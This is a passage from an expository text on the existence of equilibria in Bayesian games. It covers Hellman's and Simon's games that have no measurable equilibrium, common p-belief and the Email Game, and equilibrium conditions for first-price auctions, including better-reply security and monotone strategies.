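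| Beliefs | Absolutely continuous information | Lipschitz in own signal | Measurable in own signal |
| Equilibrium | Possibly random | Pure and Lipschitz | Pure and unique |

The Schauder argument requires a stronger assumption about information than Milgrom and Weber's. Suppose every interval of player 1's signals has positive probability, and let E be a set of player 2's signals with probability zero. Player 1 then assigns E probability zero at almost every signal, and at every signal if player 1's beliefs vary continuously. Continuous beliefs are therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution of player 2's signals, meaning that they have a density with respect to it.

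The contraction argument does not need absolute continuity. If both firms have the same cost c and both observe it, information is not absolutely continuous, but the best-reply map is still a contraction. In the unique equilibrium, each firm produces (1 − c)/3.

Milgrom and Weber's theorem is more useful when payoffs are not concave or action sets are not convex. Suppose each firm with a private cost must also pay a fixed cost of 0.16 if it produces anything. Profits then jump at zero output, but we can remove the jump by treating "stay out" as a separate action from "pay the fixed cost and produce nothing". The action set is still compact and payoffs on it are continuous, so the theorem applies. Paying the fixed cost to produce nothing is never a best reply, so the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original game.

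In a symmetric equilibrium of this game, a firm enters only if its cost is below about 0.075, which happens with probability 0.30. Its output falls from 0.437 at a cost of 0 to 0.4 at the threshold, and is zero above it. The game had no symmetric pure equilibrium when both firms were known to have zero unit cost. Private costs create one because each firm's cost determines whether it enters, and its rival cannot predict the decision. The Lipschitz argument cannot yield this equilibrium because the strategy jumps at the threshold.

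Where the Lipschitz argument applies, it gives more information about behaviour and makes computation easier. A finite list of actions, one for each point on a fine grid of signals, approximates a Lipschitz strategy. Tao and Xu's *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces* (2024) uses Schauder's theorem to extend the argument to games in which a player's available actions depend on the player's signal and, as in Debreu's theorem, on what the others do. Su and Xu report that the equilibrium is unique under suitable conditions if available actions depend only on the player's own signal, but that uniqueness can fail if they also depend on rivals' actions.

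## Signals that rule out equilibrium

Milgrom and Weber's theorem assumes absolutely continuous information. Without that assumption, even a game with two players and two actions each can lack an equilibrium. In *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, Hellman (2012) constructed such a game from a model by Yehuda Levy in which each generation's payoff depends on what the next one does.

### Hellman's game

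The version below keeps Hellman's payoffs but uses a simpler set of states from the *Online Appendix* by Friedenberg and Meier (2015). Nature tosses a fair coin infinitely often and records the results as x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where each term is 1 or −1. One more toss determines which of the two players is active. The active player observes all of x. The other observes only Sx = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), which is x without its first term. Neither player learns who is active.

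Both players then choose U or D. The inactive player receives 0, and the active player receives the following payoff.

| Active player's choice | x₀ = 1, other plays U | x₀ = 1, other plays D | x₀ = −1, other plays U | x₀ = −1, other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

A player who observes y is active with probability 1/2, whatever y is, because x and Sx are both sequences of fair coin tosses. The player's choice affects their own payoff only if they are active, and in that case the other player observes Sy. Let q be the probability that the other player chooses U at Sy.

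- If y₀ = 1, the player prefers U when q > 0.3 and D when q < 0.3.
- If y₀ = −1, the player prefers D when q > 0.7 and U when q < 0.7.

A player wants to match the other player's action at Sy if y₀ = 1 and to do the opposite if y₀ = −1. The other player's best action at Sy depends in the same way on the first player's action at SSy, and so on without end.

Information is not absolutely continuous here, because a player who observes y assigns probability 1/2 to the other having observed exactly Sy, even though every sequence has prior probability zero. In Hellman's original version, the players also observe their position in the chain. Each considers three states equally likely, except that one player knows the state when it is at the start of the chain.

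### Why no measurable equilibrium exists

Strategies must be measurable for expected payoffs to be defined. The proof that no measurable equilibrium exists begins by showing that the players almost never randomise.

Let mᵢ be the probability that player i receives a signal at which i randomises. A player randomises at y only when indifferent, which requires q = 0.3 if y₀ = 1 and q = 0.7 if y₀ = −1. In both cases the other player is randomising at Sy. For any sequence z, the signals (1, z) and (−1, z) are equally likely and lead to the same q, which cannot equal both 0.3 and 0.7. Player i therefore randomises at no more than one of them, and only if the other player randomises at z. This gives m₁ ≤ m₂/2 and m₂ ≤ m₁/2, so m₁ = m₂ = 0.

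Write aᵢ(y) = 1 if player i chooses U at y and aᵢ(y) = −1 if i chooses D. At almost every signal, best replies satisfy

aᵢ(y) = y₀ aⱼ(Sy),

where j is the other player. Applying this equation k times gives aᵢ(y) = y₀y₁⋯yₖ₋₁ multiplied by an action that depends only on the later terms. Reversing any single term of y therefore reverses player i's action.

No measurable function has this property. For any measurable aᵢ, there is some k and some function b of the first k terms that agrees with aᵢ with probability at least 0.9. Reversing the next term, yₖ, leaves b and the distribution of y unchanged but reverses aᵢ. So b agrees with aᵢ exactly as often as it disagrees, which is half the time, a contradiction. ∎

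The proof depends on the two cutoffs being different. If both were 1/2, it would be an equilibrium for each player to toss a coin at every signal. The exact values 0.3 and 0.7 do not matter, and Hellman notes that small enough changes in the payoffs do not restore equilibrium.

Equilibria exist if strategies need not be measurable. Two states are linked if some player cannot tell them apart, and a common-knowledge component consists of all the states connected by a chain of links. Each component contains only countably many states. In Hellman's original game, one can pick a state in each component, choose an action there, and then work outwards along the links, choosing actions so that each is a best reply. Picking a state in every component requires the axiom of choice, and the resulting strategies are not measurable, so their expected payoffs are undefined.

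Hellman and Levy point out in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* that non-measurable equilibria are easy to rule out by adding a player whose payoff is an average of the others' actions. That average is undefined when the others' strategies are not measurable, so the larger game has no equilibrium of any kind. The published version of Hellman's *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014) also includes a game with no equilibrium even in non-measurable strategies.

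### Simon's three-player game

*Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* (Simon, 2003) introduced the first game of this kind, which has three players. It starts from a sequence of coin tosses that is infinite in both directions: …, x₋₁, x₀, x₁, …. Player 1 cannot tell this sequence from its mirror image about position 0, which swaps xₖ with x₋ₖ. Players 2 and 3 cannot tell it from the mirror image that swaps xₖ with x₁₋ₖ. Applying one reflection and then the other shifts the whole sequence by one place, so the players' beliefs again link each state to an endless chain.

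The payoffs are a variation on matching pennies in which player 1 wants to differ from players 2 and 3, who want to match player 1. The toss x₀ affects only player 1's payoff, and player 1 observes it. So each player knows how their own payoff depends on the actions, unlike the players in Hellman's game.

Simon shows that if the players randomise along a chain, a number f(x) that encodes the strategies of players 2 and 3 must satisfy

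f(Tx) + f(x) = 1 or −1,

depending on x₀, where T shifts the sequence by one place. Over every two steps f changes by 2, 0 or −2, like a random walk. If f were measurable, it would lie between −M and M with probability at least 0.9 for some M. By the ergodic theorem, it would then have to stay in this range for about 90% of a typical chain. But a random walk spends a vanishing share of its time in any bounded range. The remaining possibility is that some players' pure actions alternate along the chain, and Simon rules this out with a related argument.

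### Exact and approximate optimality

In a Harsanyi ε-equilibrium, no player can expect, before the signals arrive, to gain more than ε by deviating. A Bayesian ε-equilibrium applies the same limit at each signal. When ε = 0, the difference does not matter in games like these, where players always consider only finitely many states possible.

Robert Simon gives a proof that he attributes to Mertens. If strategies maximise expected payoffs in advance, the states at which some player could still gain have total probability zero. The components containing those states also have total probability zero. Each of these components has only countably many states, so it has an equilibrium of its own. Switching to those equilibria makes the strategies optimal at every signal, and it doesn't affect measurability because it changes the strategies only on a set of probability zero.

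The two concepts differ when ε is positive. Hellman showed that his game has no Bayesian ε-equilibrium for ε < 1/100. The version above has none either, by almost the same proof. A player's choice matters only half the time, so a player who can gain at most 0.01 at a signal can gain at most 0.02 when active. A choice is nearly pure if it gives one action a probability of at least 0.85.

A player's choice can fail to be nearly pure only if q is within 0.02/0.15 ≈ 0.133 of the relevant cutoff. The ranges around 0.3 and 0.7 do not overlap, and both lie between 0.15 and 0.85, so the other player's choice is not nearly pure either. As before, such choices have probability zero. When the other player's choice is nearly pure, a player can play the wrong action with probability at most 0.02/(0.3 − 0.15) ≈ 0.133. Rounding each choice to the likelier action then gives measurable functions that satisfy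 aᵢ(y) = y₀ aⱼ(Sy), which is impossible.

Harsanyi ε-equilibria nevertheless exist for every ε > 0. For example, let each player find the first run of ten consecutive 1s in their signal and multiply all the terms before it. The player chooses U if the product is 1 or the signal begins with the run, and D if the product is −1. These actions satisfy the best-reply equation except possibly at signals that begin with ten 1s. Such signals have probability 1/1024, and a player can gain at most 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15 at any of them. A player's expected gain before seeing the signal is therefore below 0.00015, and using longer runs makes it as small as desired. Hellman and Levy (2021) discuss this difference between the two concepts in *Equilibria Existence in Bayesian Games*.

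The same strategies show where Milgrom and Weber's proof fails. As the required run gets longer, the strategies converge weak* to tossing a coin at every signal. Each player's expected payoff approaches 3/8 but is only 1/4 when both players toss coins, so expected payoffs are not continuous. The limit of the approximate equilibria is not an equilibrium, because a player could gain 0.05 by always choosing U.

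Some games lack even Harsanyi ε-equilibria. Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria*, give a three-player example in which the players' knowledge links the states in a more complicated way. Jacobovic and Solan cite a later two-player example.

### Equilibria without absolute continuity

Absolutely continuous information is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist in games with continuous payoffs. Suppose two players both observe the same number s, drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Their pair of signals always lies on the diagonal of the unit square, where independent signals would fall with probability zero, so information is not absolutely continuous. An equilibrium still exists because both players know which game they are in and can play an equilibrium of that game.

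In one version of matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 + s from player 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 2/(4 + s), which is a measurable function of s and therefore a measurable strategy. If a game has several equilibria for each s, a measurable selection theorem lets us choose one for each s so that the resulting strategies are measurable, provided that action sets are finite and payoffs are bounded and measurable.

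Hellman and Levy (2017) trace the difference between this case and Hellman's game to whether the common-knowledge relation is **smooth**, meaning that some measurable function takes the same value at two states exactly when they belong to the same component. They assume that after any signal a player considers at most countably many states possible. Under this assumption, a measurable equilibrium exists whenever the relation is smooth. For every relation that is not smooth, some beliefs and payoffs produce a game without a measurable equilibrium.

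With a common signal s, s itself is a measurable function that is constant on each component and distinguishes the components. Hellman's game has no such function. Changing finitely many tosses never changes the component, so a measurable function that is constant on each component cannot depend on any finite set of tosses. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, conditional on who is active, it is constant with probability one, while each component has probability zero. Every component has an equilibrium, but no measurable strategy can combine these equilibria.

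Kojevnikov and Song describe a 2024 theorem by Levy about combining the equilibria of a game's components. The whole game has an equilibrium if almost every component has one and the division into components satisfies certain regularity conditions. The players' priors may differ, as long as they agree on which events have probability zero.

Restrictions on payoffs can also replace restrictions on signals. Einy and Haimanko (2020), in *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential*, allow any information structure. A potential is a function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. For two firms with unit costs c₁ and c₂ that sell at the price 1 − q₁ − q₂, it is

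q₁(1 − c₁ − q₁) + q₂(1 − c₂ − q₂) − q₁q₂.

This potential function is concave, so its expected value has a maximum over the firms' strategies. If a firm could gain by deviating from the maximizing strategies, it could also raise the expected potential, so those strategies are an equilibrium. This equilibrium exists even if the firms' costs depend on the coin tosses in Hellman's game and the firms receive the signals from that game.

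### Nested information

Information is nested if the players can be ordered so that each knows the signals of everyone later in the order. In Hellman's game one player always knows more than the other, but neither knows which. If player 1 were always active, and both players knew this, information would be nested and the chain would stop after one step. Player 2 would always receive 0, so any choice would be optimal, and player 1 could play a best reply to it. Information would still not be absolutely continuous, because player 1's signal would determine player 2's.

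Jacobovic, Levy and Solan (2026) prove that a game with nested information has a Bayesian equilibrium if there are finitely many actions, payoffs are bounded and signals lie in complete separable metric spaces. An earlier version proved only that approximate equilibria exist.

The approximate result uses the fact that nested information limits how many levels of belief matter. In general, a player must consider what the others believe about payoffs, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on without end. With n players and nested information, the first n levels determine the rest.

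When player 1 is the better informed of two players, Jacobovic and Solan replace player 1's belief about the payoff matrix with the nearest belief in a finite list. They then do the same for player 2's belief about both the matrix and player 1's approximate belief. The resulting game has finitely many signals, so it has an equilibrium. If the lists are fine enough, that equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the original game.

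### Players without a common prior

Kojevnikov and Song's condition for players without a common prior is called **absolute continuity of beliefs**. It requires a distribution ν under which signals are independent. If some player, after some signal, gives positive probability to an event about the other players, ν must also give that event positive probability. The condition also covers events about t₀, an unobserved part of the state that affects payoffs.

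In their Gaussian example, both players believe that t₀ has a standard normal distribution and is independent of the signals. After observing tᵢ, player i believes that the other's signal is normal with mean rtᵢ and variance σᵢ², where r lies between 0 and 1. A common prior would have to produce both players' beliefs. Its log density would contain the term rt₁t₂/σ₁² under player 1's beliefs and rt₁t₂/σ₂² under player 2's, so a common prior can exist only if σ₁² = σ₂². For example, none exists when r = 1/2, σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 2. Beliefs are still absolutely continuous, because every normal distribution with positive variance has the same zero-probability events as the standard normal distribution.

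Without a common prior, the strategies must be optimal at every signal. The proof begins with an equilibrium of the game in which signals come from ν. This equilibrium may prescribe poor choices at signals with probability zero under ν, so the proof replaces those choices with best replies. The other players also assign these signals probability zero, so the change does not affect their best replies. This step also works for some discontinuous payoffs, provided they are upper semicontinuous in the player's own action.

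The condition fails if the players observe the same continuous signal. Each possible value would need positive probability under ν, but a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many values. It also fails in Friedenberg and Meier's version of Hellman's game, where each player is certain of the other's signal, which can take uncountably many values.

### Small changes in information

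Even when equilibria exist, a small change in information can make their payoffs jump. Kambhampati (2025), in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*, begins with Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 Email Game. One variant of the game goes as follows.

Two firms decide whether to invest in a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. A firm that invests earns 1 if the market is good and the other firm also invests, and loses 2 otherwise. A firm that stays out gets 0. If both firms observe the market, then in one equilibrium both invest exactly when it is good, and each firm's expected payoff is 1/2.

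Now suppose only firm 1 observes whether the market is good. If it is, firm 1's computer sends firm 2 a message, firm 2's computer confirms receipt, firm 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

Firm 2 stays out if it receives nothing, because the market is then probably bad. If firm 1 knows that the market is good but receives no reply, the probability that its own message got lost is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.503. Firm 2 is then more likely than not to stay out, so firm 1 stays out too. The same calculation applies to firm 2 if it receives one message but no confirmation of its reply, and so on. In equilibrium neither firm invests, however many messages arrive, and both earn 0. This remains true if messages are more reliable, as long as some can get lost.

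Each firm may know that the market is good, know that the other firm knows it, and so on for many levels, but not for every level. An event is **common p-belief** if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to the event that everyone does, and so on for every level. In the message game, a good market is never common p-belief for p ≥ 1/2.

In 1996, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet used common p-belief to define when two information structures are close. Their definition compares the sets of states that each player cannot tell apart. Two structures are within ε of each other if, with probability at least 1 − ε, these sets nearly coincide for every player and this fact is common (1 − ε)-belief. In 1998, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris instead fixed the possible signals and compared the prior distributions and the resulting beliefs. Under either definition,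 close information structures have similar ε-equilibrium payoffs in every game with bounded payoffs.

Kajii and Morris conjectured that the two definitions agree if the signals are suitably labeled, and Kambhampati proves this. For small ε, if the distance under the 1996 definition is at most ε, then with suitable labels the distance under the 1998 definition is also at most ε. If the distance under the 1998 definition is at most ε, then the distance under the 1996 definition is at most (N + 1)ε, where N is the number of players. These results assume that every signal has positive probability, which excludes Hellman's game.

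They also require approximate equilibria. A player who is exactly indifferent may choose whatever suits the others, and a tiny change in beliefs can remove that indifference. Kambhampati cites a 2022 theorem by Fabien Gensbittel, Marcin Peski and Jérôme Renault. It implies that, for exact equilibria, a notion of closeness can preserve payoffs across all games only if it treats every pair of different information structures as far apart.

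Common p-belief matters because the gains from deviating must be small at every signal. If only the average gain has to be small, the firms in the message game can almost recover their original payoffs. If firm 1 invests whenever the market is good and firm 2 invests whenever it receives a message, they expect 0.485 and 0.495, respectively. Firm 1 would rather stay out when it gets no reply, but the probability of that is just under 0.01, so its expected gain from deviating, before it sees its signal, is only about 0.005.

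### Signals that depend on earlier actions

Nature alone produces the signals in all these games, and Balder's theorem does not depend on whether the signal functions are continuous. Continuity can matter when players observe something about earlier actions.

Suppose player 1 chooses x in [0, 1], and player 2 observes only whether x is above 1/2 before choosing Y or N. Player 1 receives 2 − x if player 2 chooses Y and −x if player 2 chooses N. Player 2 receives x − 0.4 for Y and 0 for N. The payoffs are continuous in x, but the signal jumps at x = 1/2.

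If player 2 learns that x is above 1/2, Y is the only best reply. Player 1 can therefore earn as close to 1.5 as desired by choosing x slightly above 1/2, but cannot earn exactly 1.5 that way. Among values of x up to 1/2, player 1 would choose 0, because player 2 cannot tell these values apart. Player 2 would then reply with N, leaving player 1 with 0, which is less than an x slightly above 1/2 would earn. So no equilibrium exists in which player 2 replies optimally to both signals. If player 2 observes x itself, which is a continuous signal, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 0.4 and earns 1.6, and player 2 chooses Y exactly when x ≥ 0.4.

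*Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals and Actions* (Myerson and Reny, 2020) gives general conditions for games with several stages. Action sets are compact metric spaces and payoffs are continuous. Each player's signal consists of exactly observed components of earlier actions and chance events, so it varies continuously with them. Chance events must also have a continuous density relative to independent draws, much as in Milgrom and Weber's theorem.

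These conditions guarantee a limit distribution over outcomes, but not equilibrium strategies. For every ε > 0, there are strategies such that no player can gain more than ε by deviating at any set of signals with positive probability, even after small perturbations that make unexpected actions possible. As ε shrinks to zero, the resulting distributions over outcomes converge along some sequence or net, but the strategies may not converge to any that the players could use.

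## The first-price auction with private values

Two bidders compete for one object. Their values v₁ and v₂ are independent and uniform on [1, 3], and each bidder observes only their own. Each bidder i submits a bid bᵢ in [0, 4]. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss breaks ties. Bidder i's payoff is vᵢ − bᵢ from winning and 0 from losing.

In one equilibrium a bidder with value v bids (1 + v)/2. Against this strategy a bid b between 1 and 2 wins with probability b − 1, so it earns (v − b)(b − 1) on average, and b = (1 + v)/2 maximises this. Bids above 2 cost more without winning more often, and bids below 1 never win.

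Explicit formulas for equilibrium bids are rare when the bidders' values have different or more complicated distributions. Milgrom and Weber's existence theorem does not apply, because payoffs jump at ties. But Reny's theorem gives an equilibrium if the game in distributional strategies is better-reply secure.

### A tie that hurts both bidders

A tie in this auction can move the object from a bidder who values it highly to one who does not. Because values are private, both bidders can lose on average. With sellers who have no costs, a tie moves customers between sellers who profit from them equally.

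In an example by Reny, each bidder bids 1 − 1/n if their value is in [1, 2] and 1 if it is higher. As n grows, these strategies converge to always bidding 1. The table shows expected payoffs averaged over each range of values.

| Value | Chance of winning, any n | Payoff as n → ∞ | Chance of winning at the limit | Payoff at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 to 3 | 3/4 | 9/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
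| All values | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each bidder expects 5/8 + 1/(8n) along the sequence but only 1/2 at the limit. Both payoffs jump down, so reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails.

Better-reply security can still hold, because a bidder can secure more than 5/8. Suppose bidder 1 always bids 9/8. If bidder 2's strategy is close enough to always bidding 1, bidder 2 bids less than 9/8 with probability at least 6/7. Bidder 1's average value is 2, so bidder 1's expected payoff is at least 6/7 × (2 − 9/8) = 3/4.

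This calculation checks only one sequence of strategies, whereas better-reply security is a condition on every limit payoff vector at every profile that is not an equilibrium. According to Reny, the 1999 paper that introduced better-reply security proves that a large class of first-price auctions satisfies it, and so obtains a general theorem on mixed equilibria.

With two bidders, a short argument covers all the remaining cases. Let x be any profile and α a limit payoff vector at x.

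- **Some bidder bids above their own value with positive probability.** Both values have the same range, so with positive probability this bid also exceeds the rival's value. Whoever wins then pays at least this bid and makes a loss. At least one bidder therefore makes such losses in the limit. That bidder can secure more by bidding their value instead of anything higher, and by raising their other bids slightly.
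- **Nobody bids above their value, but ties have positive probability.** A value exactly equal to a tied bid has probability zero, so both bidders want to win almost every tie. By bidding slightly more, each can secure nearly the payoff from winning all of them. Only one bidder can win each auction along the sequence, so at least one bidder's limit payoff is lower than that.
- **Ties have probability zero.** Expected payoffs are then continuous at x, so α is the actual payoff vector. If x is not an equilibrium, some bidder has a profitable deviation, and slightly higher bids secure almost all of what it earns.

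The first case depends on the common range of values. Suppose instead that v₁ is uniform on [2, 3] and v₂ on [0, 1], and that both bidders always bid 1. As bidder 1's bid falls to 1 from above, payoffs approach (3/2, 0), and neither bidder can secure more. The profile is not an equilibrium, so better-reply security fails, much as it did for sellers with different costs. An equilibrium still exists, in which bidder 1 always bids 1 and bidder 2 bids randomly below 1, bidding at most b with probability 1/(2 − b). Bidder 2 never wins, but bidder 1 does not bid less than 1 because bidder 2 might bid close to 1.

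### Conditions on payoffs at given signals

Instead of examining neighbourhoods of distributional strategies, one can check the original payoffs. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2018), in *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, extend uniform payoff security to private signals. A Bayesian game is **uniformly payoff secure** if, for every player i, every pure strategy sᵢ and every ε > 0, there is a pure strategy ŝᵢ such that, for all signals t and all actions a₋ᵢ of the others,

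uᵢ(ŝᵢ(tᵢ), a′₋ᵢ, t) > uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), a₋ᵢ, t) − ε for every a′₋ᵢ close enough to a₋ᵢ.

A player's replacement action can depend on the player's own signal but not on the others' signals. The replacements must also form a measurable strategy, so checking the complete-information game separately at each t is not enough. They do form one if a single measurable rule for replacing actions works at every signal.

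**Theorem (Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean, 2018).** Suppose a Bayesian game has finitely many players, compact metric action sets, bounded measurable payoffs and absolutely continuous information. If the game is uniformly payoff secure and the sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous in the actions at every signal profile, then it has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

The first-price auction with private values is uniformly payoff secure because a bidder can replace any bid below their value with a slightly higher one, and any other bid with 0. But the sum of payoffs is not upper semicontinuous. If the values are 3 and 1 and both bidders bid 1, their payoffs add up to 1, but the sum rises to almost 2 if bidder 1 bids slightly more.

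Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove a second theorem that replaces both payoff conditions with uniform diagonal security, which compares the sums of the players' gains from switching one at a time. The auction fails this condition too. With the values above, suppose bidder 1 and bidder 2 separately switch to bids of 2 and 0. If both bidders originally bid 1, their gains add up to 0, but the sum falls to almost −1 if bidder 1's original bid rises slightly. Replacing the bid of 2 cannot make up the difference, because the replacement must still beat rival bids just below 2 and so cannot cost much less than 2.

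Their theorem on auctions therefore assumes that the object is worth the same to every bidder, although each has only partial information about its value. It also assumes that a bidder's own signal and bid determine whether winning at that bid is better than losing. An all-pay auction for a prize of uncertain positive value meets this condition, because bidders pay whether or not they win and would always rather have the prize. A first-price auction for the same prize may violate it. Suppose the prize is worth (t₁ + t₂)/2, bidder 1's signal is 2, and both bid 2. Bidder 1 wants to win the tie if t₂ = 3 and lose it if t₂ = 1, so bidding slightly more would hurt bidder 1 if t₂ = 1, and bidding less would hurt if t₂ = 3.

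The first theorem applies more easily to quantity competition. Suppose the price varies continuously with total output, but a firm's cost jumps, for example because of a fixed cost or a tax on production above some threshold. A firm's profit is still continuous in its rivals' quantities, so it can secure its payoff by keeping its own strategy. The sum of profits is upper semicontinuous if total cost is lower semicontinuous. This approach doesn't require changing the action sets, whereas treating "stay out" as a separate action does.

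Kojevnikov and Song adapt the theorem to players without a common prior, but require each player's payoff to be upper semicontinuous in all the actions. It is no longer enough for the sum of the payoffs to be upper semicontinuous, because their proof multiplies each player's payoff by a different density, so an upward jump in one player's payoff may not offset a downward jump in another's. Their requirement excludes auctions in which a coin toss breaks ties, since a bidder's payoff can jump down when a winning bid becomes a tied one.

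Wei He and Nicholas Yannelis extended Reny's theorem to Bayesian games with a condition called disjoint payoff matching. It requires each strategy to have a sequence of replacements that do at least as well in the limit and whose payoffs jump at different actions of the other players. In the auction, the bids b + 1/k work for any b below the bidder's value, because each can tie only with a rival bid equal to it. Whatever the rival's strategy, at most ten of these bids can each tie with probability above 1/10. Some replacement close to b therefore has little chance of a tie, so small changes in the rival's strategy barely affect its expected payoff. Existence also requires a condition on downward jumps.

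### Finitely many strategic actions

Reny also extends the finite better-reply property to games with private signals. A Bayesian game has the **finite strategic-action better-reply property** if every behavioural profile s that is not an equilibrium has a neighbourhood U and a finite set Fᵢ of behavioural strategies for each player i such that, at every profile in U, some player i gains by switching to a strategy that follows some member of Fᵢ at each signal. The player can follow different members of Fᵢ at different signals.

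Two strategies in Fᵢ can therefore generate infinitely many deviations. For example, if Fᵢ contains "always bid 0" and "always bid 9/8", bidder i can choose any cutoff and bid 9/8 when their value is above it and 0 otherwise.

**Theorem.** A Bayesian game with this property has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies if it has finitely many players, compact metric action sets, bounded measurable payoffs, signals in separable metric spaces and absolutely continuous information.

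*Proof.* Suppose there is no equilibrium. As in the proof for mixed equilibria, by compactness, each player has one finite set of strategies such that, at every profile, some player gains by choosing from their set separately at each signal. Consider a new Bayesian game with the same signals, in which player i's actions are the strategies in i's set. After observing a signal, player i picks one of these strategies and takes the action it prescribes at that signal.

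The new game has finitely many actions and absolutely continuous information, so it has an equilibrium by Balder's theorem. Following this equilibrium produces a behavioural profile of the original game. At that profile, no player can gain by choosing from their set signal by signal, which is a contradiction. ∎

This better-reply property holds in the two-bidder auction because better-reply security implies it, even when each player must switch to a single fixed strategy.

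### Random fixed points

Bhowmik and Yannelis used a different approach to obtain pure equilibria in *Carathéodory-Type Selection and Random Fixed Point Theorems for Discontinuous Correspondences* (August 2025). A random fixed point of a correspondence φ(ω, x) is a measurable function x(ω) that belongs to φ(ω, x(ω)) at almost every state ω. To find an equilibrium as a random fixed point, they choose better replies that vary measurably with the state and continuously with the players' strategies.

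Their theorems on Bayesian games allow finitely or countably many players and make four kinds of assumptions:

- **Actions.** Each action set is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a separable Banach space, such as a Euclidean space.
- **Payoffs.** Each payoff is concave in the player's own action. Quasiconcavity would not be enough, because an average of quasiconcave payoffs over several states need not be quasiconcave.
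- **Better replies.** They satisfy the continuous inclusion property. Wherever a player has a better reply, the better replies at all nearby profiles contain the values of a nonempty correspondence whose convex hull is lower hemicontinuous. If the states are not all atoms, meaning states or indivisible groups of states with positive probability, further measurability conditions apply. Infinite-dimensional action spaces need another technical condition.
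- **Information.** In one theorem all players have the same information. In the other each player's information may differ, but it must come from a finite or countable partition of the states in which every cell has positive probability.

These assumptions allow some irrelevant jumps in payoffs. Suppose two firms choose quantities, each has one of finitely many private costs, and each receives a bonus when its rival produces more than 1/4. As in the earlier examples with a bonus, each firm's payoff jumps but its better replies do not change.

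Neither theorem applies to the auction. Each value in [1, 3] has probability zero, so no countable partition can describe what a bidder knows. Rounding values to the nearest cent would solve this, but payoffs would still not be concave. Against a rival bid of 1, a bidder with value 3 earns nothing by bidding below 1 and almost 2 by bidding slightly above 1.

### Monotone strategies

In the equilibrium with bids of (1 + v)/2, bidders with higher values bid more. In 2001 Susan Athey showed how to prove that an equilibrium exists by looking only for equilibria with this property.

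Fix bidder 2's strategy, and let W(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins. Raising the bid from b to b′ changes bidder 1's expected payoff by

(v − b′)W(b′) − (v − b)W(b).

This difference increases with v at the rate W(b′) − W(b), which is never negative. So if the higher bid is at least as good as the lower bid at one value, it is at least as good at every higher value. This single-crossing condition ensures that some best reply never decreases in v.

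If there are only finitely many possible bids, a nondecreasing strategy is a list of cutoffs, the values at which the bid rises. These lists form a compact convex set in a Euclidean space, and expected payoffs are continuous in the cutoffs. The lists that describe best replies also form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem applies. For example, if bids must be multiples of 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which both bidders bid 1 when their value is below 5/3 and 3/2 when it is higher. At the cutoff, a bid of 1 wins with probability 1/6 and a bid of 3/2 with probability 2/3, so each bid gives an expected payoff of 1/9.

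The next step is to make the grid finer. By Helly's theorem, any sequence of nondecreasing strategies has a subsequence that converges at all but countably many values. The limit is an equilibrium if the probability of a tie is zero there. This condition holds in this auction because a bidder who expected to tie would bid slightly more.

David McAdams extended this approach in 2003 to signals and actions with several dimensions. Both Athey and McAdams relied on convex sets of best replies, and Reny replaced convexity with contractibility in 2011. This helps because the set of monotone best replies need not be convex as a set of functions. Suppose a player with a signal in [0, 1] is indifferent between actions 0 and 1 at every signal, and actions in between are worse. The monotone best replies are to play 0 below some cutoff and 1 above it. The average of two such strategies with cutoffs 0.2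 and 0.8 equals 1/2 at signals between the cutoffs, so it is not a best reply.

However, the set of monotone best replies is contractible. Given any monotone best reply s and any τ between 0 and 1, the player can follow s at signals below 1 − τ and choose 1 at higher signals. The new strategy still chooses a best action at every signal, and it never decreases because 1 is the highest action. As τ rises from 0 to 1, every s changes continuously into the strategy that always chooses 1. In other games, the largest monotone best reply, if one exists, can replace the strategy that always chooses 1. We can then use a 1946 fixed-point theorem by Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery, which allows contractible values, instead of Kakutani's.

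Describing each strategy by its cutoffs removes the convexity problem here. But when signals have two dimensions, the boundary between two actions is a curve, which a finite list of cutoffs cannot describe. Two best replies can still be spliced together to form another best reply.

Monotone equilibria give clearer predictions than mixed ones, but the single-crossing condition restricts how signals can be related. If a high value made it likely that the rival's value was low, a bidder might bid less with a high value than with a moderate one. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean note that much of the auction literature assumes independent or affiliated signals, where affiliation means roughly that high signals tend to occur together. Their theorems assume only absolute continuity, but bidders may randomize in equilibrium.

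### Ties when values are interdependent

Values are interdependent when one bidder's signal affects what the object is worth to another. Suppose two firms bid for a licence. Each firm i privately knows its own strength tᵢ, and the strengths are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. A stronger rival competes harder with the winner, so the licence is worth 2 + tᵢ − tⱼ to firm i.

If a coin toss breaks ties, this first-price auction has no symmetric equilibrium. Ties cannot have positive probability, because almost every firm that might tie would strictly prefer to win or to lose all the ties, and could do so by changing its bid slightly. Without ties, stronger firms bid more, so a firm of strength t beats exactly the weaker rivals. Imitating a firm of strength r would earn it

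r(2 + t) − r²/2 − rβ(r),

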